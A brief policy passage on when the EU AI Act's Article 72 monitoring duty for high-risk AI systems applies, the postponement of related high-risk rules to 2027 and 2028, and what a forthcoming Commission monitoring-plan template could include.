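Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* lists the monitoring duty in Article 72 as applying from 2 August 2026. This fits the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, which postpones parts of Chapter III but not Chapter IX, which contains Article 72. However, like the right to an explanation, the monitoring duty has little to apply to until the postponed rules on high-risk systems take effect. Under the European Union's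 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), those rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first of those dates. The template could fill the main gap in Article 72 by including questions on how many randomly chosen outputs people will read, what error rate would trigger action, and how developers will count the errors their detectors miss.
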